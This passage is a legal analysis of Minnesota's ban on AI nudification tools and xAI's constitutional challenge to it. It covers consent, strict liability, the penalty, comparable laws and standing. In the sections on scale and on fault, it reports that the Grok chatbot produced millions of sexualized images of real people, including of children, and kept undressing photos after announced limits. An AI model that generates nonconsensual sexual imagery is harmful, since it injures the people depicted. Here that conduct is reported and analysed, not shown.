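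### Images made with consent

The omission of consent looks deliberate. In the *Prohibition on Nudification Technology*, the Minnesota Legislature copied the test for an identifiable person almost word for word from the law that *Casillas* upheld, but left out the next clause, which is about consent.

xAI argues that a picture the subject wanted does not harm the subject, so banning it does nothing for the state's purpose. The state's answer, that a consenting adult can take a real photograph instead, assumes that "the end result is the same".

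Suppose a photographer takes a self-portrait in a coat and has Grok Imagine turn it into a realistic nude for an exhibition about aging. The state has described its purpose as preventing software from exposing parts of the body that people did not choose to present, but she chose to present hers. The state's alternative, taking a real nude photograph, works if all she wants is a nude portrait. It does not work if the exhibition is about how software depicts an older woman's body, or if she finds the generated image more private because she does not want a real nude photograph on her computer, where someone might steal it.

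Minnesota's better argument is that xAI cannot tell whether a user is the photographer or a stranger who has her photograph. RAINN told legislators that fewer than half of nudify apps ask whether the subject has consented, and asking accomplishes little if a user can just tick a box. A flat ban avoids the need to verify consent, and a court applying intermediate scrutiny might accept that as a reasonable judgment, even though the ban also blocks some harmless pictures.

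The ban would be harder to defend under strict scrutiny because companies have ways to check consent. A company could compare a live picture of the user's face with the photograph, or keep records of consent, as federal law requires makers of sexually explicit films to keep records of performers' ages. The ban could make verified consent a defense, and any company that did not want to collect such records could block nudification altogether. The Supreme Court considered a similar choice in *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989). Congress had banned indecent telephone recordings to protect children, but the Court struck down that ban because access codes and credit card checks might have kept children out without cutting off adults, and Congress had no good evidence that they would fail.

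Checking consent has its own drawbacks. The photographer would have to give xAI proof of identity along with her nude image, and a determined abuser might get past the check with a stolen document or a deepfake. Minnesota would need to prove facts of this kind, but in its brief it says instead that she can use a camera.

### Images that nobody shares

xAI's other objection is that the ban applies to pictures that never leave the user's computer. Minnesota's replies, that the injury occurs at creation and that delivering the picture to the user is itself dissemination, are not equally strong.

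Treating delivery as sharing weakens the state's case for a separate law about making these images. Minnesota's 2023 deepfake crime defines dissemination as distribution to one or more people other than the person depicted. If sending a fake nude to the man who requested it counts as dissemination, a company that does so may already fall under that law when it knows, or should know, that the woman did not consent. It would then be hard for the state to argue that its existing laws apply only after the damage is done. The company would still have defenses, including that it did not act intentionally, and the law gives immunity to online services that carry other people's content.

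The reply that creating the images is itself harmful is stronger, and some familiar laws already apply before anything is shared. A man who secretly films a woman in a changing room has wronged her even if he never shows anyone the film. Many people would say the same of a man who makes realistic pornography of a colleague. The women who testified also described an injury that did not depend on knowing who had seen the pictures. Guistolise said that when she goes out to dinner, she looks around and wonders who knows. She expects to have to disclose what happened when she applies for jobs, because she does not know where the images are.

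However, a secret film records something private about the woman, whereas a fake nude is invented. An erotic drawing of a colleague in a locked diary also uses her likeness without permission, and few people would want the state to ban the tools used to draw it. Minnesota has to explain why a realistic picture should be treated differently when nobody else sees it. One possible explanation is that a realistic fake is riskier to keep, because anyone who finds it may take it for a photograph, and a digital file can spread in seconds if its maker changes his mind or loses his laptop. This risk justifies a law against making fakes as a precaution against sharing, which is a different argument from saying that the injury is complete as soon as the fake is made.

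The photographer's self-portrait shows the limit of both arguments. No one has taken a choice away from her if she keeps it on her laptop. But if a thief steals the laptop and posts the picture, the thief violates the sharing laws, and her consent to the picture's creation is not a defense under those laws.

### What the cases on fake images of children imply

The law on sexual images of children is the main body of law about harm done in making a picture. In *Ferber*, the Supreme Court let states ban such images largely because producing them requires abusing a child. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court limited that reasoning, saying that computer-generated images involving no real child record no crime and that producing them creates no victims.

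Both sides can use that sentence. Minnesota can say that a nudified picture has a victim because it depicts a real person. The Court noted that altered photographs of real children are closer to the images in *Ferber*. xAI can answer that nobody abuses or touches the person to make the picture, so any harm comes from what it shows.

The Court also rejected the government's argument that it could ban lawful images because they were hard to tell from illegal ones and might encourage abuse. A government may not suppress lawful speech as a way of suppressing unlawful speech. This is a problem for Minnesota's claim that consenting adults must give up AI nudes of themselves because the same tool produces CSAM. The state can respond that it has banned only one way of making the adults' pictures, not the pictures themselves.

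In the closest Eighth Circuit case, Jeffrey Anderson, of Nebraska, put his eleven-year-old half-sister's face on a picture of two adults having sex and sent it to her Facebook page. Judge Colloton's opinion in *United States v. Anderson* (2014) records that he pleaded guilty to distributing child pornography but kept the right to appeal. The government argued that the First Amendment did not protect such pictures at all. Turley (2014), in *This Is What We Will Do*, explains that the court disagreed, relying partly on *Stevens*, which it read as tying the exception for child pornography to abuse during production. Both people in the original picture were adults, so nobody had abused a child to make it.

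Anderson still lost. Applying strict scrutiny, the court held that the government has a compelling interest in protecting children from the harm such images do, and that no less restrictive means would have protected the girl from the harm "resulting from the distribution" of the picture, according to Justia's *United States v. Anderson* (2014).

Other federal appeals courts skip the second step. In *United States v. Mecham* (2020), the Fifth Circuit upheld a man's conviction for possessing pornography onto which he had pasted the faces of real children, and held that the First Amendment does not protect such images. The Second and Sixth Circuits follow the same rule because the pictures injure the child's reputation and emotional health, according to the law review note *No Child Was Harmed in the Making of This Video*.

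*Anderson* complicates Minnesota's simplest argument, that AI-made sexual images of children are unprotected speech and so the state can plainly ban them. In the Eighth Circuit, a fake made from a real child's photograph may count as protected speech that the state can still prohibit. The practical result is much the same, and *Anderson* also helps Minnesota because the Eighth Circuit, which is now hearing xAI's appeal, held that a ban on digitally altered sexual images of a real person survived strict scrutiny. But that person was a child and the defendant had sent the picture, so the ruling does not establish that the state may stop an adult from making such a picture of another adult.

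Cases on private possession suggest some limits on a state's power over pictures kept at home. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man merely for having obscene films in his house. The Court refused to extend that protection to child pornography in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990). In *United States v. Anderegg* (2025), a federal judge in Wisconsin applied *Stanley* to obscene AI-made pictures of children who did not exist. The judge dismissed the charge of possessing them at home but allowed charges of producing and distributing obscene images to proceed. Prosecutors appealed the dismissal.

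These rulings help xAI less than they might seem to, because a right to keep a picture at home does not include a right to have a company supply it. In *United States v. Reidel* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on mailing obscene material to adults who wanted it, despite *Stanley*. Minnesota's law penalizes the supplier and does not penalize users for keeping the pictures. But *Reidel* was about obscenity, and many realistic nudes of adults are not obscene. For those pictures, Minnesota still has to show that a narrower law would not be enough.

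### What the narrower laws cover

xAI names Minnesota's 2023 deepfake laws and the TAKE IT DOWN Act as less restrictive alternatives. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Cause of Action for Nonconsensual Dissemination of a Deep Fake* (2025), the person depicted can sue whoever shared a fake for damages, any profit made from it and a penalty of up to $100,000. The Minnesota Legislature's *Nonconsensual Dissemination of a Deep Fake Depicting Intimate Parts or Sexual Acts* makes sharing a crime, with up to three years in prison if, for example, the offender posted the fake on a website. U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) has a criminal ban on publishing fakes, with up to two years in prison when the person depicted is an adult and three when they are a minor, and a separate duty on platforms to remove intimate images. The table compares these laws with the nudification ban as they apply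 to fake images.

| | Nudification ban (2026) | Minnesota civil law (2023) | Minnesota crime (2023) | TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Body parts** | Includes genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks, breast | Genitals, pubic area, anus, partly or fully exposed nipple; also sexual acts | Same as the civil law | Uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or post-pubescent female nipple; also sexual conduct |
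| **Consent** | Makes no difference | Liability only if the person did not consent to public sharing | Crime only if the person did not consent to sharing | Crime only without consent for adults; no consent element for minors |
| **Sharing** | Not required | Required | Required, with at least one other person | Online publication required |
| **Knowledge** | None required | Sharer knew there was no consent | Intentional sharing; sharer knew or should have known there was no consent | Knowing publication, plus intended or actual harm for adults, or a sexual or abusive purpose for minors |
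| **Exceptions** | Tools that require the user's technical skill | Investigations, reporting crime, medical care, some commercial work, public interest, research and education, legal proceedings; some require labels | Same subjects, without the labels | Police work; good-faith legal, medical, scientific and educational disclosures; self-depiction; matters of public concern for adults |
| **Who is liable** | Whoever owns, controls or advertises the tool | Whoever shares the fake | Whoever shares the fake | Whoever publishes the fake; platforms that fail to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request |

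A man who posts a convincing fake nude of his former wife may be liable under Minnesota's two sharing laws and the federal one. None of the three applies if he only keeps the image on his computer, as Kelley said the man in her case did.

Grok's replies on X are harder to classify. When a user publicly asks Grok to undress someone and Grok's account posts the result, the user can say that Grok published it, and xAI can say that it did not know what Grok was posting. A prosecutor might still hold the user responsible for causing the publication. But the sharing laws were plainly written for a person who has a picture and decides to show it, and they are a poor fit for an account that makes and posts a picture in one step.

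The 2023 laws would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. According to a Minnesota House summary, they "closely resemble" the state's laws on real private images, one of which *Casillas* upheld. The federal Act is more controversial. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, calls it "a weapon of mass censorship". Such worries arise partly because a platform risks enforcement if it leaves a reported image up, but is protected from liability if it removes a lawful image in good faith. xAI's less restrictive alternative may therefore restrict a good deal of lawful speech. This does little to help Minnesota's case, though, because the federal Act applies whether or not the nudification ban survives.

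### Has the narrower approach failed?

The state argues that the other laws have not stopped the abuse, and compares relying on them to putting out buckets in a flooding room instead of stopping the leak.

The logic is sound but limited. Under the sharing laws, someone has to find the image and either identify a culprit whom a Minnesota court can reach or persuade a platform to remove it. RAINN told legislators that more than half of victims do not know who targeted them. A duty to remove an image within 48 hours of a request also does not help a victim who does not know the image exists. Mallory Jones told RAINN that a man had turned her Instagram photographs into deepfakes and posted them on several pornography sites under her name. She did not find out for over seven months, by which time the deepfakes had hundreds of thousands of views each.

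The main evidence of scale is the estimate RAINN gave legislators that Grok generated 3 million sexualized images in 11 days. It comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. The Center used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 images from more than 4.6 million that Grok had posted publicly on X, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center counted 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualized and scaled that up to 3,002,712. The Center identified 101 images in the sample as sexualized images of children and estimated a total of about 23,000.

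With a sample that large, chance has almost no effect on the 3 million figure, but it could move the estimate for children by about a fifth in either direction because that estimate is based on only 101 images. How the Center classified the images matters more. It counted realistic pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualized, and it did not separate edited photographs of real people from pictures of people Grok had invented. The 3 million figure is therefore not a count of fake nudes or of violations of Minnesota's ban.

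In a separate, more cautious estimate, The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) found that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. The two estimates differ in what they counted and over how many days, but individual lawsuits could hardly deal with abuse on either scale.

RAINN's figures on dedicated nudify services are older and predate the TAKE IT DOWN Act. They count users and visits, which shows that demand is large but not how many pictures people made or what they did with them.

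The Center's Grok study, whose sample covers 29 December 2025 to 8 January 2026, also predates platforms' removal duty under that Act. The criminal ban took effect when the president signed the law on 19 May 2025, but platforms had a year to set up a removal process, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). Free Speech Coalition's *Reminder* confirms that the removal duty began on 19 May 2026. Governor Walz signed the nudification ban twelve days before that, so legislators could not have known how well the duty would work.

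The Center found that voluntary removal was slow. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in its sample were still publicly accessible on X, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month*. The evidence on prevention is mixed. X limited image generation to paying users on 9 January and announced on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing on X. But the standalone Grok app reportedly still undressed people in photographs, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

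Minnesota's deepfake laws had been in force since 2023, and the federal criminal law for seven months, when Grok's images flooded X. None of these laws prevented it. But many of the images showed people in swimwear or underwear, which the laws do not cover, so the laws may have failed as much because of the body parts they list as because they focus on sharing. The study sampled only images that Grok had posted publicly, so it is good evidence that the laws did not deter sharing, but it does not show how many people make fake nudes without sharing them.

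The state also cites xAI's figures for 2026 as proof that existing laws are not working. Some of the company's reports of suspected child abuse material may date from after the removal duty began, but the number of reports doesn't measure how quickly platforms remove fake nudes of adults.

### What a less restrictive law might look like

In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), the Supreme Court required the government to prove that a less restrictive alternative to a speech restriction would not work. Cable companies scrambled their sexual channels, but pictures and sound sometimes reached homes that had not subscribed. Congress required the companies to scramble the channels completely or show them only late at night, and most chose late-night hours. The same law already let any household have a channel blocked for free. The Court struck down the broader rule even though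 fewer than 0.5% of subscribers had requested blocking. It reasoned that few people might have known about the option, and that the government had not proved it would fail if cable companies publicized it properly.

Minnesota quotes the Court's remark in *Playboy* that "targeted blocking" restricts less than banning, and argues that its own law is targeted because it doesn't restrict the rest of Grok Imagine. But the blocking in *Playboy* was targeted because each household decided for itself, whereas Minnesota's law blocks nudification for everyone, including people who want it for their own pictures. The equivalent of that household choice would be a register of people who do not want AI tools to edit their photographs. Minnesota would have good reasons to reject a register, since people would have to give images of their faces to companies they distrust, and the work would fall on potential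 victims. Under *Playboy*, however, the state, not xAI, has to prove that such an alternative would be inadequate.

The state also relies on *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), in which film and music companies sued the distributors of file-sharing software. The Supreme Court observed that when many people use a product to infringe copyright, suing the distributor may be the only practical remedy. This supports holding the provider of a tool responsible. But the Court held that the distributors could be liable because they had promoted their software for infringement, and that reasoning fits a dedicated undressing app better than a company whose rules forbid nudification.

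Legislators have options besides Minnesota's ban and laws about sharing. According to Levy and Ortutay, Texas made the owners of nudification websites and apps liable only if they knew that the person depicted had not consented to the image or if they failed to remove it promptly when told. A separate 2026 Minnesota bill proposed penalties for anyone who creates or shares a nudified image, with intent to harass as one of the aggravating factors. Such a law could apply to the man who kept his pictures on his own computer, if someone found them, without banning any tool.

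A website can easily avoid a Texas-style law by deliberately not finding out about consent, and punishing users works poorly when victims cannot identify them. A third possibility is Minnesota's own ban with a shorter list of body parts and an exception for verified consent. It would still apply to the company and prevent the picture from being made, so the state's comparison with buckets and leaks would not apply. The state would have to show that people need protection from realistic pictures of their thighs as well as their genitals, and that companies cannot reliably check whether the person in a photograph is the one asking to change it.

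## Liability without fault and the $500,000 penalty

In Texas, liability depends on what the owner of a nudification service knew or failed to take down. Minnesota's ban has no such condition. As xAI reads the ban, the company breaks the law whenever a user's prompt gets a realistic nude of his neighbor past its filters, however good the filters were and whatever xAI does to the user afterwards. Lawyers call this strict liability. Laws that restrict speech usually require scienter instead, meaning that the defendant knew of the wrong, intended it or consciously disregarded it. According to Levy and Ortutay, xAI also complains that the ban has no "safe harbor" for companies that make good-faith efforts to stop such images.

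### What it means to "allow" a user to nudify

xAI reads the ban as imposing liability without fault, but the ban can also be read to require fault, even though it doesn't use the word "knowingly". It forbids a service's owner to "allow" a user to access, download or use the service to nudify an image, and "allow" has two ordinary senses. A landlord who forbids dogs and inspects the building has not allowed the dog that a tenant smuggles in. If the ban uses the word this way, xAI violates it only if it knows what a user is doing or neglects to prevent it. But a goalkeeper who tries to stop every shot can still allow three goals, and in that sense xAI violates the ban whenever a user manages to nudify an image, even if xAI tried to prevent it.

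Minnesota courts presume that the legislature does not intend to violate the Constitution, which favors reading the ban to require knowledge if strict liability would make it invalid. But legislators included a knowledge requirement in the 2023 deepfake laws and left it out of the ban, which suggests that the omission was deliberate.

xAI could win the argument about "allow" and still be liable, because a second prohibition forbids an owner to "nudify an image or video on behalf of a user". Grok Imagine makes its pictures on the company's systems, so the state can say that xAI did the nudifying itself. xAI could answer that nobody acts on a customer's behalf without knowing what the customer wants. It could add that the penalty is for each unlawful "access, download, or use", which fits the first prohibition better than the second.

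In its brief, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office defends liability without fault. It could have reduced the problem by proposing that a company violates the ban only if it knew of the nudification or failed to take reasonable precautions. The office reminds the court to consider narrower readings but doesn't offer that one.

### How large the penalty could get

If each image counts as one use, the maximum penalty of $500,000 per use comes to $5 million for 10 images, $500 million for 1,000 and $50 billion for 100,000. Whether each image would count as one use is uncertain, because the legislature did not explain how to count when one request produces four versions of a picture, or when a user downloads an app and then uses it.

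The penalty is "not to exceed" $500,000, and there is no minimum, so a judge could impose $500 for a picture that got past a serious filter and the full amount for one from an undressing app. The ban doesn't list any factors for choosing the figure. In consumer protection cases, judges commonly consider the defendant's good faith, the harm to the public and the defendant's ability to pay. A company's efforts to prevent such images could therefore reduce the penalty, even though they are no defense to liability.

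The Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines also limits the penalties. *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) applied that ban to the states, and a fine is excessive if it is grossly disproportionate to the offense. A court would be unlikely to approve $50 billion for pictures that a company had tried hard to prevent. But xAI has to decide what to block before it knows what penalty a court would allow, and the $500,000 ceiling is twenty times the $25,000 maximum in Minnesota's general consumer protection statute.

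Fault may still affect punitive damages when the people in the pictures sue, because Minnesota generally allows those damages only on clear and convincing evidence that the defendant deliberately disregarded other people's rights or safety.

The maximum penalty can be high even when the error rate is low. A hypothetical filter that lets through one forbidden picture per million requests would miss 10 pictures in ten million requests and 1,000 in a billion. At $500,000 each, the maximum penalty for those 1,000 pictures would be $500 million.

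But Minnesota accounts for only a small part of Grok's use. During last winter's surge, Grok produced 4.6 million public images on X in 11 days, a rate of about 150 million a year. If Minnesotans made 1% of the requests behind them, the hypothetical filter would miss one or two images a year, and penalties would total at most $1 million. A filter that missed one in a thousand would let through about 1,500, raising the maximum to over $750 million. Private requests would add to both totals. The state could fairly argue that the ban should work this way, because a company with an excellent filter would face little risk, which gives a company with a mediocre one a strong reason to improve it.

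A company can also miss fewer fake nudes by blocking more lawful pictures. A typical filter scores each request for risk and refuses those above a cutoff. If xAI lowers the cutoff, it catches more fake nudes but also refuses more satire, swimwear and portraits of invented people. Under the ban, a company faces a penalty of up to $500,000 for wrongly allowing a picture and none for wrongly refusing one. Even a one-in-10,000 chance of a violation therefore carries an expected penalty of up to $50, far more than a company is likely to earn from one picture.

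### Why speech laws usually require fault

The Supreme Court recognized this incentive in *Smith v. California* (1959). A Los Angeles ordinance made it a crime for a bookseller to have an obscene book in his shop, whether or not he knew what was in it. The Court reversed a bookseller's conviction even though obscenity has no First Amendment protection. It reasoned that a bookseller who faced punishment for books he hadn't read would sell only the ones he had inspected, so the public would lose access to lawful books as well as obscene ones.

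In *Video Software Dealers Association v. Webster* (1992), the Eighth Circuit applied *Smith* and struck down a Missouri law that kept violent videos from minors. One of several reasons was that the law made dealers liable regardless of what they knew. The court wrote that any statute that chills First Amendment rights must contain a knowledge element. This may be xAI's best precedent on the point, because the same court is now hearing its appeal and its statement is not limited to criminal laws.

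*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) extended the reasoning to people's own words. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, and a jury convicted him of stalking without having to find that he understood how threatening they were. The Supreme Court held that the state had to prove at least recklessness, meaning he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that she would take the messages as threats. True threats are unprotected, but the Court was concerned that without this requirement, people might withhold protected speech for fear that it would be treated as a threat.

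In all three cases, the state could ban the worst material, and the fault requirement was meant to protect the lawful speech close to it. Minnesota therefore cannot fully answer xAI's objection by pointing out that Grok Imagine produces illegal images, because the objection concerns the lawful images xAI would block to avoid the risk of liability.

### Does the rule fit a civil law about a product feature?

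The Supreme Court has required fault in civil libel cases as well as criminal cases. This weakens an argument Minnesota could make, that *Smith* and *Counterman* were about criminal convictions while its ban is civil. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), an Alabama jury had awarded a city commissioner $500,000, the same amount as the maximum penalty under Minnesota's ban, over errors in an advertisement. The Court threw out the award because he had not proved that the newspaper knew of the errors or recklessly disregarded them. *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) held that in libel suits by private people, a state may choose its own standard as long as it does not impose liability without fault.

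*Gertz* fits this dispute fairly well, because a realistic fake nude gives viewers a false impression of the person in it. If a newspaper printed one believing it was genuine, the woman pictured generally could not win a libel suit under *Gertz* without proving fault. Under Minnesota's ban, she could sue the company whose software made the picture and would not have to prove fault. But the Court in *Gertz* wanted to protect publishers who make mistakes while reporting the news, and a man who orders a fake nude of a colleague is not reporting the news. The Court also gave less protection to false statements about purely private matters in *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985).

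Some civil laws restrict expression without requiring fault. A magazine that prints a stolen photograph in good faith still infringes the photographer's copyright. But Congress tied the damages to fault. A court can ordinarily award up to $30,000 per work, up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, and as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to know it was infringing. Minnesota's ban sets the same maximum penalty for every violator, regardless of fault.

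The state's better argument is that xAI differs from a bookseller because its system makes the picture. In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), the Supreme Court read a federal child pornography law to require that a distributor know a performer was underage, partly to avoid the constitutional doubts that strict liability would raise. The Court noted that Congress could treat producers more strictly because they meet the performers and can find out their ages. By that reasoning, a company that makes images might have to bear the risk of its mistakes.

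But xAI has less opportunity than a film producer to learn about the person depicted. It never meets the person in an uploaded photograph and has no identity document to check. The ban covers only real people, but xAI's software may be unable to tell a photograph of a real person from a convincing portrait generated by another AI program. The safe course is to refuse every request to nudify a realistic image, including the lawful ones.

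If a court accepted that Minnesota is regulating a product rather than speech, none of these cases would apply. States routinely hold manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, so a carmaker can be liable for a faulty brake even if it tested the brakes carefully. This argument depends on the state's earlier claim that the ban regulates a feature, which is doubtful because the feature is defined by what a picture shows. Under intermediate scrutiny, a court might still tolerate the lack of a fault requirement, but it would have to count the lawful pictures that cautious companies refuse to generate as part of the burden on speech.

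### What xAI's own figures prove

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office replies that xAI knows what its tool does. It cites the company's 50,000 suspensions and 70,000 reports as proof, and writes that xAI "cannot play the proverbial ostrich". The office also quotes SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing, in which SpaceX told investors that third parties had already used its AI technologies to spread illegal and harmful content.

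Those statements are good evidence that xAI knows some of its users make illegal images, but they do not show that it knew about any particular image in time to stop it. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Istanbul nightclub argued that social media companies had aided the Islamic State because they knew the group used their platforms and did too little to remove it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. The Court was interpreting a law on aiding terrorism, not the First Amendment, but the case shows that general awareness of misuse can fall well short of culpable knowledge.

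The comparison with an ostrich is also awkward. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court said willful blindness can count as knowledge if a defendant believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it, but xAI searched for illegal material and reported it. Federal law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it, so a company that searches more thoroughly will usually have more to report. Treating a high number of reports as proof of guilt would give companies a reason to search less.

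The totals are also a poor measure of violations, because they are not limited to Minnesota, they include blocked attempts, and they may include pictures that users uploaded. The reports averaged more than 330 a day between New Year and the complaint, and if each were a separate violation of Minnesota's ban, the maximum penalty would be $35 billion. The reports are more useful to the state as evidence of recklessness. If xAI could see from them that one kind of request repeatedly got past its filters, and left the feature on anyway, a jury might find that it had consciously disregarded the risk. The state could win such a case even under the standard in *Counterman*.

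*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) doesn't support liability without fault either. The state quotes the Supreme Court's remark about suing distributors, but the Court went on to look for evidence that the file-sharing companies intended their customers to infringe. It found that the companies had courted former users of Napster, a service notorious for pirated music, had not tried to develop filters, and earned more from advertising as more people used their software. In a footnote, the Court added that failing to prevent infringement would not be enough for liability on its own if the product also had substantial lawful uses.

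xAI has filters, forbids nudification and has taken users to court, so it compares well with the companies in *Grokster*. Its weak point is Grok's "spicy mode", which had allowed users to create explicit content, according to Levy and Ortutay. Offering explicit images is not the same as encouraging people to undress their neighbors, but a plaintiff could use it to argue that xAI invited the abuse. An app that openly advertises undressing people would lose under almost any fault standard. Requiring fault would therefore do little to protect the services that legislators most wanted to stop, although the state would have to spend more time and money proving each case.

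### Two laws that keep a fault requirement

Texas and the European Union both regulate nudification tools, and both require more for liability than a user's success in creating a nudified image. Levy and Ortutay report that in Texas, an owner who has the required knowledge or fails to take the image down owes damages to the person pictured and may face criminal penalties.

The knowledge condition is hard to satisfy for an automated tool, since nobody at the company sees the picture before the user does. The duty to take images down probably has more practical effect. It gives a company a clear way to comply, but it does not help someone whose picture a stranger has already saved.

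The EU ban is closer to Minnesota's because it also targets the tool before anyone shares an image. It was part of the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act, and it began to apply on 2 December 2026. It covers realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activities without that person's explicit consent, and separately covers CSAM. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the conditions. A company that puts an AI system on the market violates the ban in either of two situations:

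- Producing such material is the system's intended purpose.
- Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that the company observes or learns of from reports.

An organization that uses someone else's system violates the ban only if its purpose is to make such material. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) lists safe prompt design and abuse detection as possible safeguards.

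An enforcer in the EU therefore has to show that the company built the system for this purpose or gave it poor safeguards, but doesn't have to prove that the company knew about a particular image. This resembles negligence and avoids the weakness in Texas's law, because a company gains nothing by not checking what its system produces.

If a well-protected system produced the picture of the neighbor, its maker would be liable at once in Minnesota. In Texas, the company would probably not be liable until someone told it about the picture and it failed to act. In the EU, liability would depend on whether the company's safeguards were good enough, and one success by a determined user would not prove them inadequate.

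The EU's maximum fine is still severe, at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the lower of the two applies. But Jarovsky describes it as a ceiling for non-compliance, not an amount for each image. A company with €10 billion in turnover would face at most €700 million, while Minnesota sets no limit on the total penalty.

The EU ban helps xAI because it shows that a legislature can act against the tool itself, before any harm spreads, and still spare a company that took proper care. Under strict scrutiny, Minnesota would have to prove that such a law would protect people less well than its own. The EU ban has applied for only a few days, so there is no track record yet. European legislators also did not have to satisfy the First Amendment, and a company unsure what "adequate" means might still block too much.

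### What changed for Grok's users in Minnesota

xAI told the district court that it would suspend features for Minnesota users because it feared fines, according to MPR News (2026). By the time Judge Frank ruled in September, it had made several changes. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that xAI said it had disabled nudification for users in the state and put location-based restrictions on Grok Imagine. It also reported an increase of more than 10% in moderation of image-editing prompts from Minnesota.

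xAI had to disable something its rules already prohibited, possibly because it also had to stop edits that only the ban's wider definition covers. That would support xAI's complaint about overreach. Another possible explanation is that its existing controls were letting nudification through, which would support the state's case for the ban.

The 10% figure has the same ambiguity. Some of the additional prompts that xAI moderated may have been attempts to make fake nudes, in which case the ban was working as intended. Others may have been for swimwear pictures that the ban covers but perhaps should not. Only a third group, prompts for lawful pictures that xAI refused as a precaution, would show the chilling effect that worried the Court in *Smith*. A sample of refused prompts could have shown how large that group was. The state complained that xAI instead supported its motion with a single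 declaration that lacked specific detail. The figure is suggestive at best as evidence of the ban's burden on speech, and whether chilled speech justifies an injunction is a separate question.

xAI may have reason to keep the restrictions even though the Eighth Circuit has temporarily blocked the ban, as MPR News reported. An injunction against the Attorney General does not ordinarily bind people who are not parties to the case, so a woman shown in a fake nude might still be able to sue xAI herself. The state might also try to collect penalties for images made during the injunction if xAI eventually loses. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), the justices disagreed about whether an injunction protects a company from such penalties, and the Supreme Court did not settle the point.

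## Can xAI defend its users' rights and strike down the whole law?

If supplying an image generator is not speech, the free-speech rights at stake belong to users who are not parties to the case, such as a satirist who wants a picture of a shirtless senator. xAI would have to persuade the courts to let it argue on their behalf. It would then have to show that the ban violates the First Amendment often enough to justify striking down the whole law, including its use against sexual images of children.

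### Who may assert a user's rights

Federal courts ordinarily require plaintiffs to rely on their own rights. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office takes the test for exceptions from *Powers v. Ohio* (1991), in which a white defendant objected that the prosecutor had kept Black people off his jury. The Supreme Court let him assert the excluded jurors' rights. A plaintiff who wants to do this has to show three things:

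- It has suffered an injury of its own.
- It has a close relationship with the people whose rights it asserts.
- Something hinders those people from protecting their rights themselves.

The office argues that xAI's interests conflict with its users' and that nothing indicates users can't sue for themselves. It doesn't address the question of injury.

Suing would be harder for users than the state suggests. The ban does not penalize them, so a satirist could complain only of losing access to a tool. The satirist would also have to prove that Grok refused the request because of the ban and not because of xAI's own rules. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users who blamed federal officials for the removal of their posts lost partly because the platforms had their own reasons to moderate. Few people would pay for a federal lawsuit over one refused picture. In *Powers*, the Court counted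 the cost of suing over a small stake among the obstacles the jurors faced.

Christopher Kohls, who makes parody videos, challenged Minnesota's election deepfake law himself. He had posted an AI-generated video, labeled "PARODY", of Vice President Harris saying things she never said. The Eighth Circuit agreed with the trial judge that he lacked standing to challenge the law, which covers only realistic fakes, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). His case supports the state's point that creators can go to court without a company's help, but it also shows that a satirist can lose before a court considers the First Amendment.

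xAI's best precedent under the ordinary rule may be *Craig v. Boren* (1976), which the state's brief does not discuss. Oklahoma let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The Supreme Court allowed a beer seller to assert her young male customers' rights because the law forced her either to turn them away or to risk a penalty. It did not make her prove that young men were unable to sue. One of them had in fact sued alongside her, until he turned 21 and no longer had a claim. xAI faces the same choice between refusing customers and risking a penalty. The state could answer that the seller in *Craig* wanted to sell the beer, whereas xAI says it does not want to nudify anyone.

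### The looser rule for overbreadth claims

xAI argues that it does not have to meet the ordinary test because it is bringing an overbreadth claim. Courts relax the rule for such claims because people who fear a penalty may keep quiet instead of going to court.

*Secretary of State of Maryland v. Joseph H. Munson Co.* (1984) concerned a Maryland law that generally barred charities from spending more than 25% of the money they raised on fundraising costs. A professional fundraiser whose contracts with police associations exceeded the limit challenged the law on behalf of its clients. The Supreme Court let the fundraiser proceed even though the charities could have sued, and it struck the law down.

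The Attorney General's Office accepts that this exception exists but argues that xAI does not qualify. It says a plaintiff must be likely to argue the case with "the necessary adversarial zeal". That means the plaintiff must be protecting activities "at the heart of" its own injury, and its interest in defeating the law must be consistent with the free-speech interests of the people it represents. The office says xAI's interests are "actually opposed" to those of users who want nudified images, because the company forbids such images, bans people who make them and has sued users.

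Courts take conflicts of this kind seriously. In *Elk Grove Unified School District v. Newdow* (2004), the Supreme Court refused to let an atheist father challenge the Pledge of Allegiance in his daughter's school, partly because his interests and hers might conflict.

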